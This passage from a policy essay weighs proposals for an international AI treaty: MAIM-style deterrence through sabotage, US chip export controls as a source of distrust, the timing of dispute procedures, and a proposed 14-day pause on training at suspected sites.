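Critics doubt that governments could agree on the red line or even recognize it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the same institute as the draft treaty, points out that automation of AI research grows gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the plan circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but is supposed to obtain those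 inspections by threatening to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that red lines can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe, and no rival has tested the threat. This answers the demand for precision better than the problem of detecting violations, because a country can tell when its power grid has gone down but may not know what is running in a foreign data centre.

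Another objection is that sabotage only delays a project. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and sabotage slowed AI development without stopping it in the war games the MIRI author had seen. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and would be worth 100 to its government if it succeeded. Even if sabotage stopped it 90% of the time, the attempt would be worth 10 on average, so the government would go ahead. To deter the government, sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time, or the attackers would have to threaten something besides the project, which leads towards general war.

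Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence would be useful even against a determined government, which would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less risky research. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

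The comparison with nuclear weapons also breaks down in the mathematics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize that would tempt a state into a nuclear first strike as

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *π* the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and *D* the damage from retaliation. With *I* = 1, *D* = 1,000 and *π* = 0.1, the prize would have to be worth about 9,000. Doubling *D* roughly doubles that figure, so a more terrible war makes an attack less tempting. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates so completely that nobody can retaliate, and a state that holds back is just as exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival. Greater danger therefore does not restrain anyone.

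Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it relies on stopping a project early rather than retaliating later. Michael Mazarr of RAND considers that its main fault. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the Cold War rivals avoided direct war because neither could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a routine threat. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons.

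Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts their plan, and that sabotaging a bid for total dominance is self-defence. Much depends on whether such dominance is possible. Mazarr expects AI to advance unevenly and in many small steps, with no moment at which one country can subdue the rest. If so, a country would gain less from winning the race and a weaker threat would deter it, but its rivals would also have much less reason to make the threat.

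Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which relies on making the AI industry resilient. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would prevent inspectors from checking compliance with an AI agreement. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM, by contrast, is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and sabotage them, so both governments would have to leave valuable facilities exposed.

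### Chip controls and the fear of being held back

Russia complained that a power to protect civilians in Libya became a power to remove the government. The similar fear about AI is that a power to stop dangerous projects would become a way to keep a rival poor or militarily weak. American export controls on AI chips already give China a reason for this fear. These controls don't rest on a common mandate, but they are evidence of what Washington wants.

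In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The main export controls followed three weeks later. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing such controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve American technological dominance. American officials replied that the measures were narrow and aimed at military uses.

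The controls have since spread. In November 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, a rule it restated in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, could itself violate American controls and lead to prison, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

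The November 2026 rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that sell "significant" computing power to companies based in or owned from China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It sets a threshold for certain kinds of access, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

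In its announcement, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that sensitive technology must not be "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". BIS did not mention preventing accidents or keeping AI under human control. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

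BIS also extended licensing to chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it feared they might be diverted. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The exemption may exist because American companies are easier for Washington to audit, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors in all five countries. Brazil or Indonesia might expect similar exemptions for American companies if Washington helped to run an AI agreement.

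Washington has also traded its export controls for other concessions. In late 2025 it suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Washington also loosened its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review.

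These measures may have had a real security purpose even though Washington was willing to bargain over them, which a Chinese official could take as proof that they did not. Rare earths matter for weapons, so the exchange may have served American security, and a government determined to hold China back above all else would not have eased sales of the H200. But the record does show that Washington regards its lead as a security interest in its own right. An American official asked to judge whether a Chinese training run was dangerous would therefore have a motive to say yes, as would a Chinese official judging an American run.

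The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no deadline for the American and Chinese inspectors who must approve medium-sized training runs. Either government could therefore delay the other's medical or industrial models for months without accusing anyone of a breach.

Promises not to exploit such powers would be hard to believe. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a government might behave well only until AI made it strong enough to stop caring about its reputation, and that a sincere government can lose the next election. They think a rival would be easier to reassure if it were unsure that AI could make a government that dominant, since a modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack.

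### When a vote takes too long

The best argument for strong powers that one state can use quickly is that a training run might finish before a council decides what to do. Under the draft's dispute procedure, an accused state has five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the host has another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. A site with 5,000 chips of the kind described earlier could perform 10^24 operations in just under six days, and one with 50,000 chips would need about 14 hours. An accuser could request an inspection immediately, without waiting for an explanation, but the United States and China would still have to agree to it.

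A training run that barely exceeds the limit is not necessarily dangerous. The limit is deliberately cautious, and companies had already trained models with several times as much compute when the draft appeared. If a dangerous model took 10^26 operations, the site with 50,000 chips would need about 58 days to train it, which is enough time for a vote. That margin may not last, however. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the same site could train an equally capable model a year later in about 1 to 19 days.

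A penalty imposed after a training run can't undo it. Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, notes that the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Hendrycks and Khoja think getting from automated research to superintelligence would take months or years, while MIRI considers it plausible that it would happen too fast for rivals to respond. Nobody has observed such a process, so a treaty can't safely assume either speed.

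Barnett also argues that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it, and should therefore act early. That means acting on weak evidence. Suppose one suspected site in twenty hides a prohibited project, and warning signs appear at 90% of guilty sites and 10% of innocent ones. After a warning, the chance that a site is guilty is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If a government bombed every site with warning signs, about two-thirds of the sites it hit would be innocent. The need for speed therefore supports a fast, reversible penalty better than it supports a fast strike.

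### A short pause, then a joint decision

An agreement could require a site to stop training for 14 days after an event that both sides can observe, such as a broken seal, a missing log or a refusal to admit inspectors. The operator would disconnect the fast links between its chips while inspectors watched, and could keep serving customers with existing models. A mistaken pause would be tolerable, since it would cost about $34 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour even if all 50,000 chips stood idle.

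If inspectors checked 200 data centres every month and 1% of the checks raised a false alarm, they would wrongly stop about 24 sites a year. A second, independent check within a day would cut that to about one every four years, but it would not help against a rival that hacked the log to cause an alarm.

The parties would also have to decide what happens on the fifteenth day.

| Rule after 14 days | Who could block it | Who could abuse it |
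|---|---|---|
| Training resumes unless the council extends the pause | The United States or China, by vetoing an extension against itself | A guilty developer with a powerful government, by waiting |
| The pause continues unless the council lifts it | Nobody, once it has begun | The United States or China, by vetoing the end of a rival's pause |
| The pause ends when inspectors clear the site, or if they fail to report within a set time after entering | The host, but only by prolonging its own pause | Whoever controls the inspectors' appointments or budget |

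The second rule copies snapback, and it is hard to imagine China accepting that after the dispute over Iran. The third seems the most promising, because an innocent host can end the pause by letting inspectors in, and an accuser can't prolong it by voting. It would still need officials who stay in office until their successors arrive. Otherwise, one government could stop the inspections by blocking new appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals.

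Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a declared training run that showed worrying signs until it judged the run safe. But each member of the Executive Council can veto the body's decisions, so the United States and China could each cancel a pause at one of their own companies. India and France have no seat and therefore no veto. The draft also allows remote switches that the Council could use to disable chips if it couldn't verify compliance. Its commentary suggests a harsher version for parties worried about withdrawals, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's AI data centres. A government would be unwise to accept that without great trust, since its rival could use the switch on the first day of a war.

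Requiring the accuser to pause too would be one way to discourage false accusations. If Washington wanted a Chinese site closed for longer than 14 days, it would have to idle the same share of its own computing power, and so could not gain a lead by accusing China. The rule would need to specify a share rather than a number of chips, because the United States has far more chips. It would also discourage honest accusations, and smaller countries might find the burden too heavy.

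A pause cannot stop a project that inspectors haven't found, or a government that refuses to obey. In those cases, states would be left with sanctions, sabotage or force. The United States and China could agree on sanctions in advance and specify, as the Security Council did over Iran, that anything further needs a new decision. Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement might not mention the use of force, as is often the case in similar agreements. Leaving it out would not prevent an attack, but neither government would have signed a text that its rival could cite as permission for one.
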